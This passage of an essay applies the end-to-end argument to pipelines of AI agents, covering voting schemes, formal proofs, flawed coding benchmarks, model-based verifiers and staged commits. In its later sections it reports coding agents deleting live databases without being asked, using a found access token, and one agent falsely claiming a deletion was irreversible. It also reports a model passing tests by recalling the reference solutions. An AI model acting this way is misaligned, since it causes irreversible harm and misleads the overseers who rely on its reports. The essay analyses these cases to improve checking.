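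Meyerson and colleagues began to remove this dependence in a preliminary experiment on multiplication, in which agents proposed ways to split up the problem and other agents voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95 percent of those with two six-digit numbers. No one seems to have independently replicated the million-step run so far. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) cites the run to support a general theory of cross-checking agents, but describes the match as "structural rather than mechanism-level", because MAKER relies on random repetition and the theory relies on deterministic checks.

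### The Six Sigma Agent

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026), from Lyzr, a company that sells agent software, applies a similar idea to business tasks such as reconciling invoices. The system divides a task into small actions and has five agents, running on models from different companies, perform each one. It groups answers that mean the same thing and picks the answer with the largest group. If the agents disagree too much, it adds more, up to a total of 13. Patel and colleagues report that when individual agents err 5 percent of the time, the system's error rate is 0.11 percent with five agents and 3.4 per million, the "Six Sigma" standard from manufacturing, with 13.

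These rates appear to be calculated rather than counted from actual errors. According to an appendix, they "follow directly from the binomial probability formula", which gives the chance that most of a group of independent agents are wrong. The formula does give 0.116 percent for five agents, but for 13 it gives about 1.0 per million, not 3.4. The 3.4 figure is the threshold that the system was meant to reach.

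The formula also applies to a different procedure, in which all 13 agents always vote. The published algorithm stops once 60 percent of the agents agree, so three out of five is enough. Elsewhere, the paper describes a 3–2 split as bringing in more agents. Even under that rule, about 30 times in a million, at least four of the first five agents would be wrong, and if they gave the same wrong answer, the algorithm would accept it without consulting more agents.

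Correlation makes a much bigger difference. Patel and colleagues derive an upper limit on the error when agents' mistakes are correlated:

(1 − *ρ*) × (error under independence) + *ρ* × (error of one agent),

where *ρ* is the correlation. They report a correlation of about 0.08 between models from different families. With agents that err 5 percent of the time, the limit is then about 0.4 percent, or 4,000 per million, more than a thousand times the headline rate. The true rate could be well below this limit, but the derivation doesn't show that it is. They also state that the design can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. Solving their own inequality for 13 agents gives a maximum of about 0.00005. Their formula for the tolerance seems to give the share of cases that must be independent, and they read it as the share that may be correlated.

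Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting cannot correct errors that all the agents share, and they rely on different model families to make such errors rare. That may work for some tasks, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that language model judges' errors were about as correlated between providers as within the same provider.

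## What counts as an end

An intermediate check adds protection only if it catches errors that the end check would miss, so a designer has to know which check is the end check. This is obvious in the file transfer, but the end-to-end argument provides no way to find the ends of other systems. Clark and Blumenthal point out that the 1984 paper divides a system into just two parts, the communication system and "the rest", and equates the rest with the application at the end points. A server that forwards mail could belong to either part. Under the argument, functions seem to be allowed there because the server isn't one of the network's routers, but they also seem to be forbidden because nobody writes or reads mail there.

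In a mailing list message titled *end to end arguments in systems design*, Reed (2007) described the core problem as a binary choice between putting a function in the network that everyone shares and putting it outside, in machines that they don't share. He complained that the interpretations had since grown into "nearly a Talmud".

### The telephone call and the voice message

Saltzer and colleagues showed why it matters what counts as an end by comparing two uses of the same technology. One is a live call over a network that carries voices in packets. If the network tries to deliver every bit perfectly, it has to request damaged packets again and hold back later ones until the replacements arrive. The listener's telephone needs data at a constant rate, so these delays disrupt the call. It works better to play a slightly damaged packet as it is, or to fill the gap with silence, noise or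 a copy of the previous packet. Because speech is redundant, the listener can usually still follow it. A listener who misses something can say "excuse me, someone dropped a glass" and ask the speaker to repeat it. The ends are the two people, who do the checking and retrying themselves.

Telephone engineers already relied on people in this way. Saltzer and colleagues mention that exchange designers thought a failure that lost a single call wasn't worth a recovery procedure, because the caller would probably redial if the call mattered.

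A voice message uses the same kind of packets as a live call, but a machine stores them for someone to play later. Short delays do little harm because nobody is listening yet. Accuracy matters more because the listener won't be able to ask the speaker to repeat a sentence. The message can be repaired only while the caller's telephone still has the speech, and the listener is absent then, so the reliability measures that would have spoiled a live call are useful here. The storage machine can put packets in order and discard duplicates, and Saltzer and colleagues treat it as the receiving end for those functions. Different functions may therefore have different ends, even within one application.

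Nothing in the packets distinguishes a live voice call from a recorded message, so the designer has to know what people are using the system for. This is why Saltzer and colleagues called the end-to-end argument a guideline and "not an absolute rule".

Later engineers have found the ends harder to identify. *Definition of End-to-end Encryption* (Knodel, 2023), a draft for an Internet standards body, allows an end to be a user, a device or a set of devices that one user controls. *Internet Society Panel* (Marsan, 2014) reports a discussion in which Andrew Sullivan, an architect at the infrastructure company Dyn, observed that applications no longer have clear end points with a network in between. Programs assemble applications as they are needed from components across the network. Harald Alvestrand of Google said in the same discussion that a design is wrong if its designer can't say what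 the ends are for a specific function. Both could be right, because the designer of an application with no obvious ends has to choose some.

### The person in St. Louis

The file transfer has a similar ambiguity. Clark and Blumenthal observe that computers A and B are ends both as the source and destination of the data and as stand-ins for whoever wants the file moved. To separate these two roles, they imagine a person in St. Louis who wants to move a file from a computer in San Francisco to one in Boston. She gets a strong checksum of the file from the San Francisco computer and tells the two computers to carry out the transfer. Then she gets the checksum of the copy from the Boston computer and compares the two values herself.

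The computers are the ends of the transfer, but they are only agents of the person who wanted it. She is the principal, whose purpose the transfer serves. For that purpose there is one end, and it is in St. Louis, although the file never goes there.

Her procedure guards only against damage in transit. She trusts that each computer calculates the checksum correctly and reports the actual result, that the file in San Francisco is still the one she stored, and that the Boston computer will keep its copy. She could check some of this, for example by having the San Francisco computer recalculate the checksum on several days to see whether it changes. But every precaution relies on some machine. If no part of the system is reliable, Clark and Blumenthal conclude, being careful is "either extremely complex and costly, or essentially impossible". To decide where the ends are, she also has to decide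 which parts to trust.

TCP's checks end before a transferred file reaches the disk, but textbooks often treat TCP as the end point of the transfer because it runs on the destination computer. Moors points out that TCP "merely resides in the end-system". Applications rely on TCP's checks because the destination computer is trusted to handle the data correctly after that. Moors concludes that this trust, rather than the end-to-end argument, justifies the choice.

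In the mailing list thread *Protocols breaking the end-to-end argument*, Richard Bennett agreed that the file transfer application is the end point, which makes TCP an intermediate level. He went further, claiming that Moors had shown the original argument to be circular and inconsistent with its own example. Another participant, Noel Chiappa, replied that he "didn't see that at all". Bennett seems right about TCP but wrong about the circularity. The careful file transfer goes beyond TCP's checks by reading the file back from the disk. Developers who rely on TCP alone accept the risk of errors that this extra check would catch.

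### Trust-to-trust

Clark and Blumenthal generalise from cases like these by replacing "end-to-end" with "trust-to-trust", the principle that a function belongs "at a point where it can be trusted to do its job". The principals decide which points those are. Clark and Blumenthal suggest drawing a circle around each user and the services they have chosen to trust, and treating the whole circle as one end point. On this view, someone who chooses a mail provider and lets it filter spam has extended their end to include the provider's server.

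They give several reasons for delegating a check to an intermediate point:

- The user may not want to make the effort of doing it well.
- The intermediate point may have more information. A spam filter works better if it can compare mail sent to many recipients.
- Stopping unwelcome traffic early saves the user from receiving and storing it.
- A virus might attack the user's machine before a virus checker there could detect it.

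They also mention keeping copies of data at intermediate points, which makes delivery faster and more reliable.

Stopping traffic early is the weakest of these reasons, because it mostly saves work. The shared spam filter can add protection because it may recognise messages that the recipient's own machine could not, and the virus checker can do so because it acts before the machine is compromised. Under a purely geographical reading of the end-to-end argument, both would be misplaced.

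The principal should keep control of the delegation. Clark and Blumenthal describe how a guest can lose it when a hotel network intercepts outgoing mail and sends it through the hotel's own server. The hotel means to help, since some mail servers refuse connections from distant places, but it has overridden the guest's choice of server. Clark and Blumenthal want protocols that always let each component identify the others it is dealing with, so that nobody can insert a service unnoticed. They also recommend limiting what each delegate can do. For example, a user who trusts a server to forward a message but not to read it can encrypt the message.

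They worry less about delegation to servers than about people being unable to trust their own computers. Under the heading "The ultimate insult", they describe spyware, programs that record keystrokes, and criminals who secretly control many other people's machines. Moving functions to a well-run server only partly solves the problem, because the user still needs a trustworthy path from the server to the screen and keyboard. If the user's machine can alter the display, it can falsify both the result and any report that the result passed a check. It can also interfere with the user's choice of delegates, so the user, as principal, no longer has a dependable way to exercise control.

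### What control by the principal rules out

An obvious objection to trust-to-trust is that it can justify placing a function almost anywhere. The original argument directed designers towards the ends, but trust-to-trust gives no direction until someone decides which places are trustworthy, and people disagree about that. For example, Clark and Blumenthal use it to defend handing functions to service providers, while *Trust-to-trust design of a new Internet* (2017), a Princeton thesis, uses it to propose a new architecture and counts people's dependence on remote servers among the problems of the old one.

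The words "can be trusted" are also ambiguous. If they mean that a place really is reliable, the principle nearly amounts to putting functions where they will work. If they mean that the principal trusts the place, the M.I.T. programmers satisfied the principle, because they trusted the network, but the gateway still corrupted their files.

Requiring that the principal control the end answers part of the objection, because it rules out every placement the principal did not choose. The hotel's mail server fails this test however well it works. So would many of the intermediaries that *The Rise of the Middle and the Future of End to End* (Kempf and Austein, 2003) describes. Some third parties enforce good behaviour between people who don't trust each other, but others impose policies for their own purposes, such as taxation or censorship. Kempf and Austein hold that the end points, and their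 users in particular, must ultimately decide which third parties to trust.

A principal who controls the choice of delegate can still choose badly, so it also needs some way to find out when a delegate has failed. The Internet Architecture Board, which advises on the Internet's technical design, reviewed a proposal for services inside the network. Like Clark and Blumenthal, it thought that one end or the other should have to authorise each service explicitly. It also wanted the humans responsible for the ends to be able to detect inappropriate behaviour by the service. Clark and Blumenthal attributed this to an instinctive distrust of anything that runs on a server, and replied that most users lack the skills to verify what a program does, wherever it runs.

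They are probably right about the skills, but people can detect a failure without inspecting a program. The users of the failing mail server in Africa did so by putting numbers in the subject line. If trust-to-trust required some test of this kind, it would rule out much more, including the M.I.T. programmers' unexamined reliance on the gateways.

By analogy with the original argument, Clark and Blumenthal considered a rule that people should solve what problems they can themselves before involving a third party, but they admitted that it "may be nonsense". The original argument assumed that the network was unreliable, and there may be no similar reason to distrust a third-party service. For example, buyers and sellers who distrust each other do better with a credit card company than without one. According to *A social embedding of network security*, most activity on a network is between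 parties who only partly trust each other, and there "we replace trust with constraint", which includes checking, validation and witnesses. This raises the question of who is in a position to check.

### Three marks of an end

For checking, it is possible to be more definite than "a point that the principal trusts". Whoever makes an end check needs:

- access to the original requirement;
- sight of the actual result;
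- power to refuse the result before it takes effect.

In the file transfer, neither computer can check the copy by itself. B's half of the program can read the new copy from the disk, but it has no independent record of what the copy should contain. A's half has the original checksum but cannot read B's disk. The two halves have to work together to compare the copy with the checksum and withhold the commit if they don't match. For checking purposes, then, the end is the whole transfer program. This fits the wording of the 1984 paper, which assigns the function to the application, not to a computer.

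The example also shows that the marks can be indirect. A's half checks the copy only through a number that B's half reports, so the check is only as reliable as that report. The person in St. Louis depends on such reports from both computers.

The owners of the M.I.T. source files, with their old listings, had the first two marks of an end but could not refuse the transfers, because they had already finished. A checker can refuse only if it has the option of returning no result. *VReAct* (2026) proposes an agent that returns either an answer that named verifiers have accepted or an abstention.

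### Who has the marks in a pipeline of agents

The last agent in a chain is not necessarily the end, even though it sees what is about to go out and can often stop it, because it may know the requirement only in the version that the previous agent passed on. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) shows the same limit in a form of verification that replays an agent's work to confirm that its declared model produced the output. If an attacker has compromised one agent and nobody can replay its work, the next agent may still pass its own replay, but this proves only that it faithfully processed the input it received. The paper therefore treats verifiability as a property of the whole chain, which starts with a human as the anchor of trust. An honest mistake by an earlier agent would get past the last one just as easily as an attack.

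The monitor in *Silence Is Endorsement* was last in its chain and could refuse requests, but it judged a paraphrase of the evidence. Replacing the small model that wrote the summaries with a larger one usually preserved the wording about verification, yet the monitors still approved many of the risky requests. Typical summaries stated the authorization in the main clause and left the warning to the end. The two models before the monitor also changed the note's length and tone, so the lost or weakened warning may not explain the whole effect. But the result suggests that a checker needs the original text, even when a summary appears to keep every point.

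The last agent in a chain is not necessarily an end. An agent that only sends an email others have drafted, for example, may not know what the email was supposed to achieve. A designer could make it an end by giving it the original request word for word and the authority to hold the email back.

An orchestrating agent divides a job among other agents and collects their work. It usually receives the request directly and can send work back, but it may see only the other agents' reports of what they did. As a remedy, *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) describes running the action in an isolated environment and observing its actual effects. If an agent reports that it has deleted a file, the verifier checks whether the file is gone.

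To act as an end, the orchestrator also has to check the work against the request itself rather than against its own plan. If it misread the request when it divided up the job, every piece can match its instructions and the whole can still be wrong, just as votes on single moves could not reveal a flaw in the plan for the Towers of Hanoi.

The human who asked for the work is the best source for the requirement, since it came from them. Whether they have the other marks of an end depends on how the pipeline is set up. Someone who asks for a repair to a program and receives only the message "fixed, all tests pass" has seen a report but not the repaired program itself. If the program is already running, they have also lost the chance to refuse it. They are still the principal, but they can't make an end check until the pipeline shows them the result and waits for them to accept or refuse it.

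A third party may have a requirement that nobody in the pipeline represents. Suppose a landlord uses agents to gather information about applicants and write a report on each one. The landlord wants a quick and useful report, but an applicant also needs it to be about her and not someone else with the same name. She probably never sees the report, learns of it only through a rejection, and has no power to stop it.

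Clark and Blumenthal observe that "one actor's end is another actor's middle", and they recommend analysing a system from every actor's perspective. For the landlord, the pipeline ends when the landlord accepts the report. For the applicant, that acceptance is an intermediate step towards a decision about her home, and it tests the report against the wrong requirement. The landlord could give her the role of an end by showing her the report and letting her correct it before making a decision. Otherwise, someone who can see the report and refuse it has to test it against her requirement as well as the landlord's.

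## Whether the end is able to check

A file transfer has an original to compare the copy with. People who ask agents for work such as a proof, a bug fix or a market report rarely have a correct version to compare the result with, because they would not need the work if they did. So premise 3, that an end can test the final result against the requirement, may hold for some kinds of work and fail for others.

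End checks differ mainly in what they compare the result with. The table lists four kinds, starting with the strongest.

| What the check compares the result with | Typical work | How a wrong result can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | Copying a file | Two different files happen to share a checksum |
| A formal statement, by way of a proof that a small program checks | Mathematics | The statement does not mean what the person asked |
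| Executable tests | Software | No test exercises the faulty behaviour |
| A model's understanding of the request | Reports, informal proofs | The model overlooks the error |

A check can also falsely reject a correct result. In a file transfer, a momentary fault while B reads the copy back could cause this, and a retry would normally succeed. When the check is a set of tests or a model's judgment, the same false rejection can recur on every retry.

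### Formal proofs

A proof assistant is software that checks mathematical proofs step by step. To use one such as Lean, an author has to write both the theorem and its proof in a formal language in which every symbol has an exact definition. The work has four stages:

1. The author writes the theorem as a formal statement, using definitions from a shared library or new ones.
2. A mathematician, a search program or a language model finds a proof by any method at all.
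3. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps.
4. The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, checks that the steps obey the rules of the logic and that together they prove exactly that statement.

Almost all the trust rests on the kernel. If a language model produces a thousand bad proofs before a good one, the kernel rejects the bad ones. Because the kernel is small, experts can read it closely, and other programmers have written independent versions that can recheck the same proof. Formal checking suits language models because they make plausible mistakes. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, propose formal proofs as a remedy for this unreliability.

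However, the kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what somebody asked. In Lean, for example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. Suppose someone asks whether two different natural numbers can have a difference of zero. They can't, but if the formal statement carelessly uses Lean's subtraction, the kernel will accept 3 and 5 as an example. It will also accept a proof of any theorem whose assumptions contradict each other, because everything follows from a contradiction.

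The question is translated into a formal statement before the kernel's check begins, much as the M.I.T. gateway swapped bytes before it computed the new checksum. The kernel therefore can't catch an error in the translation, and a person has to look for one by reading the statement and the definitions behind it. That is usually far less work than checking the proof, but the reader has to know both the subject and Lean.

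In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results on long-standing problems, such as how densely spheres can pack in high dimensions. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal model found the arguments, using about $2,000 of computation at the company's usual prices, then formalised each one in Lean. The business news site Quartz (2026) reported that the published files contained no "sorry", the word that marks a missing step in a Lean proof, and took this to mean that every step was verified.

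The absence of "sorry" is good evidence that the proofs are correct, but it doesn't show that they prove the right statements. Counting "sorry" would also miss a claim that an author assumed by declaring it an axiom, although Lean has a command that lists the axioms a theorem depends on. Because one model wrote both the arguments and the formal versions, it could have carried a misreading of a problem from one to the other. OpenAI's staff helped with the formalisation and took responsibility for the results.

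### The 722 manuscripts

Two months later, on 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts in 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42 percent of the main results had formal proofs in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs might contain errors.

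OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing 722, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised fourteen others. Accounts differ on who found the problem. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI, while Infobae's later article credits outside experts.

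A kernel would have stopped a sign error like this, because the next step would not have followed. But the fourteen revisions included corrected claims and clearer hypotheses, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). A Lean proof can expose a claim that is false as stated, but it can't show that a paper's English text makes the same claim as the formal version.

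For results without a Lean proof, the end check is an expert reading the argument. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at M.I.T., expected most of the results to be right or repairable, but expected some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was worried about the majority that had not been formalised. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. He considered seven relevant and found only one with formal verification in Lean. Another mathematician's colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have released the verified manuscripts first, which would have put the end check before the commit, at least for those results.

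Formalising a result can take much less time than finding it. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI said its model spent 88 hours on a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion, and another 17 hours on formalisation and verification. But this is one case, and a field whose basic definitions nobody has yet written in Lean would need more preparation.

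The source of the questions was also in doubt. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that some were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this. If the mathematicians were right, those results had no human question for the formal statement to match. The kernel could still establish that the statement was true, but as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* points out, a formal proof doesn't establish that a result is new or important. Someone who wanted new and useful mathematics would have to check for novelty and usefulness separately.

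### Tests that refuse correct work

An executable test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. The comparison is exact but covers only that input, and most programs have far more possible inputs than anyone could test. The results depend heavily on who chose the test cases and what they had in mind.

SWE-bench, a benchmark for coding agents released in 2023, shows this well because people have examined it closely. Each problem pairs a bug report or feature request from one of 12 open-source Python projects with the change the project's developers made in response. An agent sees the report or request and the code as it was before the change, but not the tests. It passes if its proposed change makes the relevant failing tests pass without breaking the ones that passed before. In 2024, OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of these problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench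 Verified, to remove problems with unfair tests or vague descriptions.

Many remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems, or 27.6 percent of the 500, that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4 percent of the 138:

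- In 35.5 percent, the tests demanded details of implementation that a correct solution need not share. One test imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so many valid solutions failed.
- In 18.8 percent, the tests covered features that the description left out. One description mentioned a single fault, but the tests came from a change that fixed three.
- The remaining 5.1 percent had other problems.

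These percentages are shares of the 138 audited problems, not of the full benchmark of 500. The 59.4 percent is 82 problems, or about 16 percent of the benchmark. The audit gives no figure for the other 362 problems.

The choice of sample also affects which flaws the audit could find. OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed. A test that rejects correct work makes a problem harder to pass, so the sample should contain many such tests. A test that accepts wrong work makes a problem easier to pass, which would tend to keep it out of the sample. The audit therefore provides evidence about false rejections but very little about false acceptances.

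An agent that writes a correct patch without the function name the tests require will fail however often it retries. To pass, it must guess what the reference solution looks like or have seen it before. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't explicitly mention, and in its written reasoning the model recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. A pass on tests like these may show only that the model remembered a detail like this.

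OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a similar audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers the 731 public tasks, on which the best pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review, and the other 445 were not reviewed further. Coding agents working under a researcher judged 200 of the flagged tasks broken. In a separate review, engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. These counts are 70 and 87 percent of the flagged tasks, but OpenAI bases its estimate that about 30 percent are broken on their shares of all 731 tasks, 27.4 and 34.1 percent.

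This audit did look for tests that let incomplete work through. The engineers judged this the most common problem in 9.4 percent of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1 percent. This was the largest difference between the two reviews, probably because a missing test is harder to notice than an unreasonable one.

### Tests that accept wrong work

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified to measure false acceptances directly. They first had a model add tests for relevant code that the existing tests never ran. Then they had it write plausible but wrong patches that passed the original tests, and add more tests to catch any that the first added tests missed. Finally, they ran the new tests on 11,041 patches from the 30 leading agents, all of which had passed the original tests.

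The new tests rejected 2,184 of these patches, or 19.8 percent, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent. In one problem, a database program had to pass a password to another program as text. The original tests tried only passwords that were already text, so they accepted 25 patches that would have failed on a numeric password.

An earlier attempt to strengthen the same benchmark had rejected only 105 of the 11,041 patches, or about 1 percent. Yu and colleagues examined the same patches but searched harder for errors. So an estimate of how often tests accept incorrect work is usually a lower limit, and nobody knows how many more errors a third attempt would find.

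The stronger tests also had the opposite fault. The researchers inspected all 500 problems by hand and found 53 where the new tests required details of the reference solution, which they corrected. If they had excluded those 53 problems instead, the new tests would have rejected 1,683 patches, about 15 percent of the total. Their method also needs a correct solution to start from, which someone giving an agent new work doesn't have.

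SWE-bench uses only some of the tests that a project's developers have written, but running all of them may not be enough either. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) compared the developers' own solutions with patches that had passed SWE-bench, and generated tests on which the two behaved differently. On average, 82.7 percent of the patches that differed in this way still passed the developers' full set of tests. A difference in behaviour isn't always an error, so this figure is not the share of wrong patches that the tests accept, but it suggests that the full set would miss most of the suspicious patches.

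A patch can also behave correctly and still be unacceptable. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 patches from agents, without telling them whether a human or an AI had written each one. The maintainers would not have accepted about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some did not fix the fault or broke something else, while others were badly written or ignored the project's standards. Most maintainers would count code quality as part of the requirement, but the tests did not measure it.

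This human check was far from exact. The maintainers approved only about 68 percent of the 47 human-written patches METR gave them, all of which the projects had already merged. The estimate of one half allows for this. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated checks, and the agents could not revise their patches after a review. METR suspects that better instructions would fix many of the problems, and the newest model it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, so the exact share may not apply to current agents. But newer agents still face tests that don't measure code quality.

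### Models that judge models

Results in research mathematics often have neither a formal proof nor a test. OpenAI tried a model on ten research-level problems and noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review". In *VIVA LA VIDA* (2026), Xu, Zheng and Han studied a system that used language models in place of expert reviewers.

The system worked on an open problem about communication. Alice wants to send Bob a message by exchanging bits with him, while an adversary erases some of the bits sent in either direction. The problem is to find the largest fraction of erasures that a scheme can withstand. Mathematicians had already built a scheme that withstands 3/5 and proved that none can withstand 2/3.

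Xu and colleagues ran the system three times, once each with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 as the prover. The runs took 186 hours and cost $5,694 in total. In each round, the prover wrote an attempt, and a coordinator decided whether it claimed to be a complete proof, without judging whether it was right. If it did, three verifiers built on the same three models reviewed it, and all three had to approve. Another component extracted lemmas (smaller results that might help later) from the attempts and reviews and stored them in a library that every run shared.

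Twelve attempts reached the verifiers, and none received unanimous approval. In 10 of the 12 cases, approval was impossible because the Claude verifier had returned no readable answer (eight times) or a technical error (twice). The system recorded both failures as "not approved", just as it would a reasoned rejection, and one such entry was enough to block a proof. The runs finished normally, and nothing alerted the researchers to the fault.

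Refusing a result when the check breaks down is sensible, and careful file transfer does the same. But transfers normally succeed, so repeated failures point to a fault. On an open problem, a working check would probably also produce twelve rejections in a row. The system could have avoided this confusion by recording "no verdict" separately from "rejected", as Xu and colleagues recommend. A designer could also submit a proof known to be right and see whether the verifiers can approve it.

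A five-level limit on how deeply provers could call further provers also failed silently, and one run with the Gemini prover reached 108 levels.

In three of the twelve cases, the Gemini verifier approved an attempt that the GPT verifier rejected. Each attempt claimed that the answer was 2/3, and Gemini called one of them "mathematically rigorous, complete". Xu and colleagues conclude that a system with a single verifier would have announced a solution three times, but this is true only if that verifier was Gemini. With either of the others alone, the system would have announced none. They also credit the use of different models for blocking the three approvals, but acknowledge that they did not test whether a second opinion from the same model would have done as well.

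At least one of the two verifiers was wrong in each of these cases. It was probably Gemini, but no expert examined the disputed proofs. So even after the experiment, none of the verifiers has a measured false acceptance rate.

The reviews also caused problems. Of the 93 lemmas added to the library, 24 came from critiques of rejected arguments. One critique pointed out that a proof's equation gives *p* = 4/9, not 5/8 as the proof had claimed. The library stored this correction without the warning that it concerned a faulty argument, so a later prover could have taken it for an established fact about the problem. The summaries studied in *Silence Is Endorsement* also kept claims but dropped the warnings attached to them.

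Provers did see these lemmas. Of the library's 1,469 answers to provers, 174 cited at least one lemma from a critique. Most of those answers went to the run with the GPT prover. None of that run's attempts reached the verifiers, so it produced no critiques of its own. The filter on ordinary proof attempts worked better. It extracted an average of 0.25 lemmas per attempt from eight attempts that a model had fabricated when instructed to, compared with 3.82 from genuine attempts.

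The 24 lemmas are not necessarily false, and two of the four that Xu and colleagues quote are true but useless. The other 69 had not been approved either. The researchers did not test whether the critiques' lemmas made later attempts worse, and they did not find the exact cause of the Claude failures. The study covered three runs on one problem and twelve verifications, so its proportions can't be generalised to other systems. It is more useful for showing that a check made of models can appear to work while being unable to approve anything.

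### Work that satisfies the premise

Premise 3 holds for copying, and for any work where the person can state the requirement precisely and the result comes with evidence that a simple program can check. Formal proofs and school timetables are examples. A program can easily confirm that no teacher has two classes at once, even if the timetable was hard to find. In both cases, someone still has to make sure that the formal requirement matches what the person actually needs.

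For software, the end can check only the behaviour that the tests cover, and the tests may also include requirements that nobody asked for. For reports, advice and informal proofs, a model's judgment may catch many errors. But nobody knows how often it accepts faulty work until someone tries it on comparable work with known answers, and getting those answers requires a stronger check.

One piece of work can contain several of these kinds. In the landlord's report on an applicant, a program can compare the date of birth in a court record with the one on the application and confirm that every passage quoted from the record appears there word for word. But deciding whether the record gives a fair picture of her as a tenant takes judgment. A designer can therefore strengthen the end check by asking agents for evidence that can be assessed without a model, such as exact quotations and calculations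 that a program can repeat. The end check will still miss some errors in the rest of the work, and catching them may require intermediate checks.

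## Effects that occur before the end check

An end check can recognise every wrong result and still run too late to prevent harm. Premise 4, that a failed attempt does no harm and the program can repeat it, holds for a careful file transfer but not for many agent pipelines, because a stage in the middle pays an invoice, deletes records or sends a message.

Suppose a shop uses five agents to refund $120 on order 81. The first finds the order, the second decides the amount, the third tells a payment service to send the money, the fourth updates the shop's accounts, and the fifth emails the customer. An end check then compares the whole result with the customer's request. If the first agent picked order 18 by mistake, the check will detect the error only after the $120 has gone to the wrong person.

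Suppose a shop's refund process pays out on the wrong order in one run in ten, the end check is perfect, and retries are independent. To complete 1,000 correct refunds of $120, the shop also makes about 111 wrong payments, totaling about $13,300. A check just before payment that catches nine in ten of the wrong orders cuts the wrong payments to about 11. The end check would have caught these errors too, but only after the money was paid. So the rule that an intermediate check adds protection only by catching what the end check would miss holds only where failed attempts do no harm.

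### Two deleted databases

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations and payments. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* quotes the founder, Jeremy Crane, as saying that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, which developers use to try out changes. When it ran into a mismatched credential, it deleted a storage volume without being asked to. The deletion took nine seconds and had no confirmation step.

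Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, published its own account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Abdelwahab explains there that the agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to send the deletion command through Railway's API, the interface meant for programs. Railway's web dashboard would have allowed 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the API deleted the volume immediately.

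Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). But some harm had already happened. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* reports Crane's statement that some rental firms could not find records for people arriving to pick up their cars. Even a perfect check of the agent's finished task would have come after the deletion.

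In the other case, from July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software, according to *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025). The user, the investor Jason Lemkin, seemed to believe the agent's claim that it could not undo the deletion. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a University of Alicante blog, The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that included database changes, and Replit did recover the data. An agent's own report is evidently a poor guide to whether an effect is reversible, so the designer has to find that out from the tool, preferably in advance.

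### Holding effects back

The strongest remedy is to let nothing take effect until the end check has passed. This is harder when several systems have to act together, since one may go ahead while another fails. Two-phase commit is the standard solution. One program, the coordinator, manages the others. With the end check added, a refund would go like this:

1. The coordinator asks each system to prepare. The payment service reserves $120 without sending it, and the accounts program writes an entry without making it final.
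2. Each system saves enough information to finish or cancel its part even after a crash, then votes yes or no. After voting yes, it may not cancel on its own.
3. The end check compares the prepared refund with the customer's request.
4. If every vote is yes and the check passes, the coordinator records a decision to commit. If a vote is no or missing, or the check fails, it decides to abort.
5. The coordinator sends the decision to every system until each one acknowledges it. The payment service then either sends the money or releases the reservation.

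Saltzer and colleagues called this protocol "a sophisticated end-to-end acknowledgement". The votes come from the applications that will do the work, and the protocol stays correct even if the network loses, reorders or duplicates messages. The main drawback is that if the coordinator crashes after the votes, the $120 stays reserved until the coordinator recovers.

Most outside services cannot prepare an action without doing it, so some recent systems hold back the agent's request. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools. It makes file changes in a private copy and puts outgoing actions in an outbox. At the end of the task, it checks all of them together and either releases or discards them.

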